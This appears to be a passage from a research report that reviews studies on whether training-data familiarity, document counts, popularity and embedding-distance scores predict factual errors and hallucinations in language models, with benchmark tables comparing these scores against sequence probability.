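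Yauney and colleagues also built a case in which similarity to the training data stays almost the same while difficulty changes. They tested Pythia with two questions about the same 1,000 posts, drawn from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. Pythia could tell which forum a post came from, but it did no better than chance at telling whether the post had gone up before or after noon. This is an extreme example, since hardly anyone could work out the time of day from a post about bicycles.

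Similarity did track performance when they translated the forum posts out of English. Accuracy fell gradually as they translated a larger share of each post. They saw the same pattern in XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. For this experiment they measured similarity by comparing token frequencies rather than embeddings, which separated English from the other languages but could not finely rank those languages. So moving far enough from the training data does lower accuracy. But translation also makes the question harder for the model to read, and reading is not the difficulty in the question about Orlbeck's birthplace.

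Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis. All of their benchmarks may be so close to C4 and the Pile that the remaining differences are too small to matter, and models with more than 7 billion parameters might behave differently. For this report, their results are also limited because their embeddings came from a separate encoder, whereas most novelty scores use the model's own internal states. Their benchmarks also mostly test reasoning and language understanding, so they are indirect evidence about factual recall.

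### Counting documents that contain the fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a narrower measure, the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their software matched names in the text to entries in a database, and took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes on a 128-core machine. The count is rough, because when they read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

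Even so, the number of matching documents predicted accuracy well. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when 10 documents matched and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Kandpal and colleagues found the same trend in every model they tested, and also on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. The theory of facts seen once doesn't specify how often a model has to see a fact to retain it, but ten times was usually too few for models of that generation.

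This count can differ greatly from the resemblance that Yauney and colleagues measured. The question about Orlbeck resembles thousands of short biographies, yet there might be no documents that mention both him and his birthplace. The oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower has a very large count, though its resemblance may be low.

A corpus can also mention a person often without stating a particular fact about them. If 500 recital listings name Orlbeck but none gives his birthplace, his name is fairly familiar to the model, but it has had no chance to learn where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by counting documents that contained only the entity in the question, or only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy over the whole dataset, but neither did among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The overall correlation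 arose because common entities tend to appear alongside many others.

Unlike a novelty score, Kandpal's count cannot be used directly to warn that a model may not know an answer, because counting the documents that contain the right answer requires knowing that answer. The count is useful because it shows what such a warning would have to track. Counts for TriviaQA questions were similar in rank across five public corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a public corpus can probably be used in place of a secret one.

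In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) made the count more precise. They studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on an open collection of 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best matches from a keyword search, kept the pages that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether the passage really answered the question. In all but the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest, with 561 million parameters, got almost everything wrong regardless of the number of supporting pages.

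Gu and colleagues found supporting pages in the training corpus for about two thirds of the Natural Questions items. The 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 19.6% of these questions and only 0.8% of the rest. Given these figures, a detector that could look up whether the corpus contains the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.68 for this model's errors. It would miss most of the errors because the model failed to learn most of the facts in the corpus. Larger models learn more of them, so the presence of a fact should be a better indication that the model will answer correctly.

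Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, separated how often a person or thing is mentioned from how often the exact name in the question appears. For example, the footballer Pelé also appears in text as Edson Arantes do Nascimento. A text-based measure of familiarity would mainly reflect the name used in the question, but a model might have learned the fact from passages that used either name.

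They counted how often each entity and each name appeared in the training data of three open model families, then measured how well each frequency predicted accuracy with the other held constant. When questions used the standard Wikipedia name, entity frequency still correlated positively with accuracy (0.15 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia), while name frequency had almost no correlation (−0.01). When questions used alternative names, both frequencies mattered, and in the largest model tested, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, name frequency mattered more (0.11 against 0.07). A model can therefore draw on text that used a different name, but an unfamiliar name may still keep it from retrieving the fact. All of these correlations are small, and even 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The counts are also of entities and their names, not of the particular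 facts in the questions.

### Popularity and newer models

When a model's training data is secret, researchers often use popularity in place of document counts. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used templates to generate about 18,000 questions about people, films, books and other entities. It sorted the entities into three levels of popularity, measured by traffic such as votes or, where there was no traffic data, by the number of known facts. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of the questions about the most popular entities, 33.4% for the middle level and 19.0% for the least popular.

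GPT-4 got only 46% right even on the most popular tenth of the questions in the top level. The popularity of the relation being asked about, such as a person's birthplace or a college's sister college, had a much less consistent effect. GPT-4 did somewhat better on common relations, while its predecessor ChatGPT did somewhat better on rare ones. The relation largely determines how a templated question is phrased, so this is another sign that familiar phrasing is a poor indicator of whether the model knows the answer.

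Sun and colleagues also told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. GPT-4 declined 36% of the questions about the most popular entities and 65% of those about the least popular. Among the questions it attempted, its accuracy was 63% for the most popular and 54% for the least, a much narrower gap than before. GPT-4's refusals evidently already reflected much of the effect of popularity, so a separate popularity score would have added less. This was not true of Llama 2, whose 70-billion-parameter version fell from 35% to 14% accuracy on the questions it attempted.

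These models are old, and the newest evidence changes how to interpret the decline. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two of them in reverse, and required the model to answer each one correctly in most of its attempts.

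Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

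Kandpal and colleagues interpreted the low accuracy on rare facts as a failure to learn them. They estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In current frontier models, much of the low accuracy appears to come from facts that the model has stored but does not produce. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about such a fact may therefore miss an answer it could have found by reasoning for longer.

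In the storage test, the Wikipedia passage may help the model infer the answer, although Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess. Every fact also comes from Wikipedia, which models have probably seen many times. The 95–98% therefore does not cover facts that appear only elsewhere, such as a birthplace mentioned only in a parish newsletter.

Popularity alone would predict this kind of error only modestly well. Suppose half of a test's facts come from the most visited fifth of pages and half from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro would answer correctly on about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. A detector that used only which half a fact came from would have an AUROC of about 0.65, even though the test includes only the extremes of popularity.

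Calderon and colleagues also compared questions whose wording closely followed the Wikipedia text with natural rephrasings. In 104 statistical tests, they found no significant difference in performance. Giving models the full passage that precedes a fact did help them produce it.

In small models too, how often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether the model recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and checked its answers every 20,000 steps. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but between checks it forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared between one and ten times.

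### Runs of words from the question and the answer

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested a simpler form of textual familiarity. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens from RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus, and counted how often runs of one to five tokens from a question or an answer occur in it. They then checked whether these counts predicted errors by models trained on the same corpus.

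The counts for the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without a supporting text. So questions made of more common word sequences were slightly more likely to get a correct answer. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, the counts for the question were not measurably related to correctness. That makes sense, because the answer is in the passage and the model does not have to remember it.

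An AUROC of 0.6 is about what the perfect familiarity detector scored in the thousand-question example, and the reason is similar. A model fails many questions made of ordinary words and answers many that contain sequences it has never seen. In NQ-Open questions, 44% of the five-token sequences are absent from the 1.3-trillion-token corpus. Zhang and colleagues give the ordinary phrase "asked king to send him" as an example. They counted only exact matches, so a paraphrase in the corpus did not make a question count as more familiar.

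The counts for generated answers followed an S-shaped pattern. Very common answers were often hallucinations, because models fall back on memorised or stock phrases. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to name real entities, and the more common ones were more often correct. A single threshold cannot make good use of this pattern, because a higher count is a good sign only up to a point. A distance score that always treats answers closer to the training data as more reliable would have the same problem.

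The most reliable single predictor was the average log-probability of the answer, which is high when the model gave a high probability to each token it produced. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, first using this log-probability alone and then adding corpus counts and the log-probability of the question. Half of the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

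| Dataset and classifier | Answer log-probability only | With the added features |
|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA, shallow decision tree** | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 |
| **TriviaQA, neural network** | 77.6 ± 2.3 | 78.1 ± 1.8 |
| **NQ-Open, shallow decision tree** | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 |
| **NQ-Open, neural network** | 54.6 ± 11.1 | 58.8 ± 10.2 |

On TriviaQA the gain is under one percentage point, well within the variation between runs. The gain on NQ-Open is 14 points, partly because the baseline is weak. A plain cut-off on log-probability reached 64.2% there, better than the decision tree that used the same information, and the gain over the cut-off is about 8 points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the raw counts with a more standard n-gram score, which measures how predictable each token is from the ones before it, none of the classifiers on NQ-Open beat the cut-off.

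Part of the gain on NQ-Open also came from a formatting fault. The model sometimes produced "Q:" instead of an answer, apparently copying the layout of its prompt, and these outputs fell within a narrow range of the n-gram score. A decision tree trained with that score grouped them among 57 hallucinated outputs. Detecting such outputs is useful, but it is unrelated to whether the model knew the answers.

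Searching for the question and answer together comes closer to measuring how new each fact is, as the theory requires. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the entities in a generated claim appear near each other in the pretraining corpus. If they never do, the system treats the claim as a likely hallucination and retrieves documents. For "Orlbeck was born in Linz", it would look for passages that mention both Orlbeck and Linz, and it would not need the right answer in advance.

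This check is still imperfect because entities can appear together for other reasons. For example, Orlbeck might have given a recital in Linz. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which uses corpus counts as a reward in training, reports that the share of true statements rose steadily with frequency across five levels. But it found that the counts can penalise rare true facts and reward false claims about familiar entities, so the method adds a separate reward for correct answers.

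### Evidence from changing the training data

Most of these results are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues say this about their own. Questions about rare facts might be harder for some reason other than the number of relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by checking how well human annotators answered the questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not inherently harder.

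"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" (Kandpal et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained. They sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

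This is good evidence that training on documents about a fact causes the model to learn it, with two reservations. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. More importantly for distance scores, the documents that mention both Dante and Florence are probably also among the closest to the question in embedding space. Deleting them reduces both how often the model sees the fact and how closely the question resembles the training data, so this experiment alone cannot separate their effects.

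The best evidence that resemblance matters comes from another training experiment, reported in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). It is close to what Yauney and colleagues had suggested, which was to train models on data chosen to be more or less similar to a task. The paper's method, BETR, embeds benchmark questions and a sample of web documents, ranks the documents by similarity to the questions, and trains a classifier to extend that ranking to the full pool. By default it keeps the top 10% of the text. Across a range of model sizes, this selection improved performance on 9 of 10 benchmarks and matched a strong existing selection method with less than half the computing power.

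So embedding similarity can identify text that improves a model at a kind of task, and the benchmarks included TriviaQA. But BETR changes what a model learns, whereas a novelty score has to sort questions for a model that is already trained. Selecting pages that resemble trivia questions probably gives the model more pages full of facts, which raises its average score. A higher average does not show which trivia questions the model can answer, so BETR's result is compatible with the null result that Yauney and colleagues found within tasks.

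Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, came closer to separating resemblance from shared content. They searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text similar to benchmark problems. On MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, the model's accuracy was 66.0% before further training. Training it on the most similar non-duplicate texts changed this to 68.6% or 65.3%, depending on which part of the training data the texts came from. Training on new versions of half the problems, with the same logic but different surface details, raised accuracy on the other half to about 86–88%. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, training on the most similar texts lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

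The comparison is imperfect because the most similar texts for MuSR were not very close (a cosine similarity of about 0.4), and some of the gain from the new versions may have come from the worked reasoning that a stronger model wrote for them. The new versions also barely helped on ZebraLogic, and both benchmarks test reasoning rather than knowledge of facts. But at least on MuSR, text with the same content helped a great deal, while text that was only similar did almost nothing.

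Spiesberger and colleagues also found that embedding similarity was informative in one range. They compared programming test problems with training texts. At the low end of the similarities they examined, almost none of the texts contained the same problem, but above 0.8 between 60% and 85% did. Very high similarity can therefore be a sign that the content was in the model's training data. Low similarity to the nearest document is much less informative, because the model may have learned the relevant information from text that looks different. For facts, even very high similarity may mislead, since a text about Einstein's birthplace is very similar to a question about Orlbeck's without answering it.

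The measure of closeness that best predicts whether a model knows a fact is therefore how many documents contain that fact, in any wording. A prompt's embedding might still carry some of that information. The experiments in this section used separate encoders or counted words and documents, so they cannot rule out that a model's own internal state after reading Orlbeck's name reflects how much it has learned about him. A correlation over thousands of questions also cannot show how less familiar wording affects a model's recall of a single fact. Testing that requires keeping the fact fixed and rewording the question.

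## Benchmarks of distance scores as predictors of wrong answers

Distance scores became popular because they distinguish one kind of text from another very well. Several groups have tested whether they also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using internal embeddings from the model that gave the answers.

### Telling kinds of text apart

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether distance from a reference set of newsgroup posts could pick out texts from seven other datasets, which included film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that processes text but was not built to generate it. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 for six of the seven datasets and 0.990 for the other.

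They also tried a harder version, in which the familiar and novel texts came from different categories of the same news dataset. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.550, barely better than guessing, and the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell to 0.816. When they first trained RoBERTa to classify the familiar categories, Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.877, although it became slightly worse at separating whole datasets. They explain that the original model puts all texts from one domain into a single cluster, and that training on categories splits it up. The differences a distance can detect therefore depend on what the model learned to separate in training, as with the image classifier that confused dogs with cats. Questions about Orlbeck's birthplace and Einstein's come from the same domain, so the harder version is the closer analogy, though it still tests whether distance detects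 a new topic, not a missing fact.

Ren and colleagues applied these scores to models that generate text. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, the relative Mahalanobis distance of the input separated those articles from chat dialogues with an AUROC of 0.999, and from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.828. Perplexity, which rises as the model gives its own output a lower average probability, had lower AUROCs of 0.851 for the dialogues and 0.424 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

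Ren and colleagues then tested whether distance predicted the quality of the output by calculating Kendall's rank correlation between each score and human ratings. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. Positive values in the table mean that better summaries tended to get scores indicating less doubt.

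| Score | Within BBC articles | Across all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative distance of the article** | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| **Relative distance of the summary** | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| **Perplexity and summary distance combined** | 0.250 | 0.415 |

With 100 summaries, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction, so neither distance had a measurable relation to quality among BBC articles. Across all four sources, both distances predicted quality better than perplexity did. This is due to mixing sources, as in the earlier example of trivia and biomedical questions, because the summariser did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and those kinds had larger distances.

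Distance is useful in that situation, partly because perplexity becomes less reliable there. On chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation with quality was only 0.068. Distance can also be right when the dataset labels are misleading. Legal texts came from a different collection than the translation model's training data, but distance did not flag them as new, and the model translated them well. Almost half of the distinct words in those texts had appeared in its training data.

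Translation was also a partial exception to the null result within a single domain. The relative distance of the input had a correlation of 0.147 with translation quality, compared with 0.309 for perplexity and 0.321 for the two combined.

### Distance from a task dataset

A general-purpose model answering trivia questions is more like the summariser working only on BBC articles, because the questions all come from the same source and differ mainly in whether the model can answer them correctly.

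Vazhentsev and colleagues tested distance scores with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on eleven datasets. They first took the usual approach of reducing each text to a single embedding, and tried Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance, and a variant that compresses the embeddings and limits the influence of outliers. The PRR was mostly close to zero or negative, so rejecting the most distant cases was no better than rejecting cases at random. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but even there the distances did no better than sequence probability, which requires no reference set. Taking the embeddings from earlier layers did not help.

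*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 46 scores on three models: Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The first task asked short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages. The second asked about invented things, and the model was supposed to say it did not know of them. The third called for long factual answers. In the fourth, the model worked from supplied documents, and people marked any statement the documents did not support. The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad answers, averaged over the three models.

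| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short factual questions** | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| **Questions about invented things** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| **Long factual answers** | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| **Answers from supplied documents** | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Across four tasks and three models, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were both among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations. No score was reliable in all of them. Sequence probability, for example, was nearly useless for one of the Llama models on supplied documents, with an AUROC of 0.53.

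The short factual questions are the most relevant here because they are the same kind of question as where Orlbeck was born. On these questions, Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47 for the three models, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that one reason is that these distances measure how typical an answer is, and a hallucinated answer need not be unusual, since it comes from the same model as a correct one. For example, "Orlbeck was born in Linz" is just as typical an answer as "Mozart was born in Salzburg".

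That explains an AUROC of 0.5, but many of the values are well below 0.5, which means bad answers tended to be closer to the centre than good ones. For questions about invented things, the reference set is a likely cause. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to 1,000 training examples from each task. This task has no example answers, so the reference embeddings presumably came from the models' own replies, most of which were bad. In the test, Mistral 7B went along with the invention in 1,875 of 2,000 cases.

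For example, suppose every refusal lies at +1 along some direction in the embedding space and every made-up description lies at −1. If the reference set has the same mix as the test, its centre is −0.875. A made-up description is then 0.125 from the centre and a refusal is 1.875 away, so the score flags the refusal as doubtful. If the reference set contained only refusals, the centre would be +1, and the same formula would flag every made-up description instead.

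Real embeddings follow this pattern less consistently. The AUROC on this task was 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.18 for Llama 2 7B, but 0.60 for Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 13B declined more often than the other two, though it still went along with the invention 83% of the time. A developer cannot fix the score just by reversing it, because the right direction differs between models and finding it requires graded answers.

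Answer length may instead explain the low values for supplied documents. Agnimo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in an answer. If the tokens varied independently, the variance of this average would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so a 200-token answer would have a quarter of the expected squared distance of a 50-token answer. Longer answers would therefore look more familiar. On this task they were also more likely to contain a hallucination. For Llama 2 13B, the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.70 for Mistral 7B, 0.60 for Llama 2 7B and 0.75 for Llama 2 13B. Reversing Mahalanobis distance would give 0.76, 0.67 and 0.77, so both measures have their lowest AUROC for Llama 2 7B and their highest for Llama 2 13B. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, but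 it would account for hallucinated answers tending to have smaller distances without involving what the model knows.

These numbers do not settle how well distance predicts wrong answers. Human labels for the document task covered the answers of six models, and Agnimo and colleagues used only the three small open-weight ones, which date from 2023. On the short factual questions, the models were right only 7% to 13% of the time. The distances were also measured from the embedding of the answer, not the prompt. The closest test of the prompt itself is the input distance of Ren and colleagues. Within a single domain, it had almost no relation to the quality of summaries and a weak relation to the quality of translations.

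A reference set of 1,000 examples is also very small for this purpose. An embedding in Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, but 1,000 examples can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so software has to correct the estimate first, and the score depends partly on that correction.

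Agnimo and colleagues' results for a hybrid score suggest that this was a real problem. The score converts an answer's perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to percentiles of the reference set and averages them. Its mean AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks, although averaging in such a different score with equal weight should have changed the ranking. Probably, almost every new answer lay further from the centre than almost every reference example, so all new answers received nearly the same distance percentile. If so, the distance score marked everything outside its 1,000 reference examples as novel. A larger reference set would fix that, but it would not by itself make novelty a sign of error.

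### Changing the reference set to correct answers

The toy example with refusals suggests that a reference set built only from good answers would work better. Vazhentsev and colleagues built theirs only from the token embeddings of answers they had graded as correct, and measured a separate distance for each token of a new answer.

For tasks with short or numerical answers, an answer is graded correct if it exactly matches the reference answer. For most other tasks, it is graded correct if it scores above 0.3 on an automatic measure of agreement with the reference. Each layer of the network has its own centre and covariance, so averaging the distances of a new answer's tokens gives one number per layer.

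They then combine the distances from different layers. Because these distances are often strongly correlated, they first compress them into ten numbers, then fit a linear regression to predict answer quality from those numbers. To keep the two stages separate, they fit the reference set on one part of the training data and the regression on the other, then refit the reference set on all the training data.

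This method therefore uses grades twice, to choose the reference examples and to train the regression. The regression can learn that a greater distance at some layer goes with better answers, and count it in the answer's favour. So although the final score is built from distances, it does not assume that distant answers are more likely to be wrong.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the effect of the first use of grades separately, by comparing reference sets of correct answers with reference sets of all answers at each layer, before adding the regression. Keeping only correct answers consistently improved the scores, most of all on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. On these two it added 0.2 to 0.3 to the PRR, about as much as the whole PRR of the finished distance scores on TruthfulQA (0.23 to 0.25). Filtering probably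 helps so much on TruthfulQA because a popular misconception is false but very familiar, and an unfiltered reference set would include the model's own repetitions of it.

The pass mark also affected the result on MedQUAD, where 0.3 worked better than 0.1 or 0.8. A mark of 0.1 let wrong answers into the reference set, and 0.8 left out some correct ones. The pass mark made little difference on most other datasets.

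The next table shows how well the finished method worked, measured by PRR, with Llama 3.1 8B on six question-answering tasks. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for Mahalanobis distance and the second for relative Mahalanobis distance. The last column shows results with sequence probability added to the regression.

| Task | Sequence probability | Supervised distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
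| **TriviaQA (trivia)** | 0.69 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| **SciQ (science questions)** | 0.58 | 0.39, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.54 |
| **CoQA (questions about a passage)** | 0.45 | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.42 |
| **TruthfulQA (misconceptions)** | 0.28 | 0.23, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| **GSM8K (school mathematics)** | 0.38 | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.64 |
| **MMLU (multiple-choice exams)** | 0.41 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.82 |

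On TriviaQA, the distance scores achieved only about half the gain of sequence probability, even when they used grades twice. Adding them to sequence probability raised the PRR by at most 0.02, so they contributed almost nothing beyond the model's own confidence.

On MMLU, by contrast, distance alone did better than sequence probability, and the two together reached a PRR more than twice that of sequence probability. This may be because MMLU covers dozens of subjects, from school mathematics to law, and a model is much better at some than at others. A score that differed by subject could be trained to rate answers in the weaker subjects as less reliable, without any information about whether the model knew the answer to a particular question. TriviaQA questions are much more alike, so this would help less there.

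A further experiment makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained the method on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the one left out. They also used a hybrid that combines relative Mahalanobis distance with sequence probability by a different rule. When they left out MMLU, the training data contained no multiple-choice questions of that kind, so the method could not have learned from graded MMLU answers which subjects were hard. The hybrid still reached a PRR of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for sequence probability. This is the study's best evidence that distances from correct answers contain information that carries over to new kinds of question.

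The method did not transfer as well to the other tasks. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the hybrid scored within 0.01 of sequence probability alone, so distance added almost nothing. The version that feeds sequence probability into the regression got worse, falling from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA, below the 0.28 of sequence probability alone. The five datasets in this test did not include TriviaQA. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise using the method carefully outside the area of its training data, which limits its value to developers who want a warning about unfamiliar questions.

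Another test used individual claims from longer texts by Mistral 7B. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.65 for detecting false claims. The probability of the claim scored 0.62, and a probability measure that also checks whether the model's alternative wordings would change the meaning scored 0.72. Combining that measure with distance gave 0.75.

These gains are modest, but the combined methods added only 5% to 8% to the time it took to produce an answer, while methods that compare several sampled answers added 315% to 700%. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples worked nearly as well as several thousand, so a developer with a few hundred graded answers from the relevant task might reasonably use such a score.

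### Distances from things other than training data

Papers on some recent detectors also describe them in terms of distance and geometry, and report better results. Whether these results support the claim about novelty depends on what each detector measures distance from.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, start from the last step of the network, where the model chooses the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, w. The model multiplies these by the current embedding z, adds a constant b if the model has one, and gets a score for each token. The token with the highest score is the most probable. Between any two tokens there is a boundary in the embedding space where their scores are equal. If c is the favoured token and a is an alternative, the distance from z to that boundary is

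|(w_c − w_a)ᵀz + (b_c − b_a)| / ‖w_c − w_a‖.

For example, suppose the embedding has two dimensions, "Paris" has the weights (3, 0), "Lyon" has the weights (0, 4), and there are no constants. The difference between the two weight vectors has length 5. At z = (2, 1), Paris scores 6 and Lyon scores 4, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. At z = (4, 1), the scores are 12 and 4, so the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. A short distance is the warning sign here, because a small change in the embedding would change the answer.

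The gap between two tokens' scores is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 2 means Paris is about 7 times as probable as Lyon, and a gap of 8 means it is about 3,000 times as probable. This distance is therefore a rescaled form of the model's confidence in its choice. An oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower could produce an embedding unlike any in the reference set but still far from the boundary between Paris and Lyon.

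Training data enters the method only when Liu and colleagues divide each boundary distance by the distance between z and the average training embedding. They cannot compute that average for a real training corpus, so they substitute the point where the model's scores for all tokens are as close to equal as possible. For the Llama model in their main experiments, this point is the origin.

They tested the substitution on a related score, which measures how closely z minus the average points in the same direction as the weights of the favoured token. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the score had an AUROC of 0.628 when the average came from the task's own training set, slightly below perplexity's 0.632. With the substitute, which uses no task data, the score's AUROC rose to 0.661.

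Their boundary score did better still, scoring 0.692 on CommonsenseQA and 0.764 on GSM8K, where perplexity scored 0.696. It also beat perplexity on TruthfulQA. But they acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. The boundary score averages over every step of an answer, which presumably helps more when the model writes out its reasoning than when it gives a short answer, such as the name of a city. So the method helps least with the kind of question the novelty claim is about.

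*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinations as anomalies that lie outside the region of the embedding space where true statements cluster. Its detector compresses the model's final embedding and passes it to a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes a probability density exactly. The detector treats a low density as a warning of hallucination. The paper reports AUROCs of up to 0.99 on tests that include TriviaQA.

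Nielsen and colleagues train their density model on pairs of embeddings, one from a factual answer and one from a hallucinated answer. An ordinary density model would learn only from true examples and treat anything unlike them as suspect. One part of their training raises the density of the factual embeddings. The other part penalises the network whenever the log-density of the factual embedding does not exceed that of the hallucinated one by a set margin. If the margin is 2 and the log-densities are −3 for the factual embedding and −4 for the hallucinated one, the gap is 1 and the penalty is 1. Training adjusts both the circuit and the compression to widen the gap.

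The detector therefore learns where hallucinations are and moves them to the outside. This is closer to training a classifier on labelled examples than to measuring an answer's distance from familiar text. An AUROC of 0.99 is good evidence that the final embeddings of the two kinds of answer differed in those datasets, but it is not evidence that a detector trained only on factual answers would have classed the hallucinated ones as unfamiliar. Training on such pairs can also pick up any other consistent difference between the paired answers, such as length or style.

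Other methods measure how far apart several answers to the same question are. If a model answers "Linz", "Graz" and "Salzburg" when asked three times for Orlbeck's birthplace, the answers are spread out and the model is probably guessing. There is no such spread if it answers "Paris" every time to the question about the Eiffel Tower. These methods use no reference set, so they don't directly measure how familiar the question is.

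These methods do much better on short factual questions. In the benchmark of Agnimo and colleagues, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.50, the best scores based on agreement between sampled answers reached 0.75. Vazhentsev and colleagues included a method that draws five answers and measures how widely they spread in the model's own embedding space. Without using any grades, it reached a PRR of 0.62 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 for the supervised distances from correct answers. On trivia questions, the distances between answers in the embedding space are evidently more informative about errors than the distance from a reference set.

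On the questions about invented things, many of the agreement scores fell to about 0.5 or below. A model can be consistently wrong, for example by accepting every time that an invented thing is real.

### Could better layers or references rescue the claim?

Poor choices in computing the distance scores may explain the poor results. Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that performance may depend on the layer, the reference data, the background corpus and how the embeddings are compressed. They used small reference sets that probably contained many wrong answers, and they averaged over all the tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues changed several of these choices and got much better results with the same basic formula.

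The argument for using better layers is partly right, since the middle layers usually worked better than the last one when each token had a separate distance. But the best layer differed between tasks and models, and a developer finds it by grading some answers and checking which layer best predicts the grades. The regression does the same thing for all the layers at once. A developer who has those grades can more simply train a classifier on the embeddings, without computing any distances. In the same benchmark, one such classifier had a PRR of 0.52 on TriviaQA, well above the supervised distances, but it did worse than they did on many other tasks and mostly failed outside its training domain.

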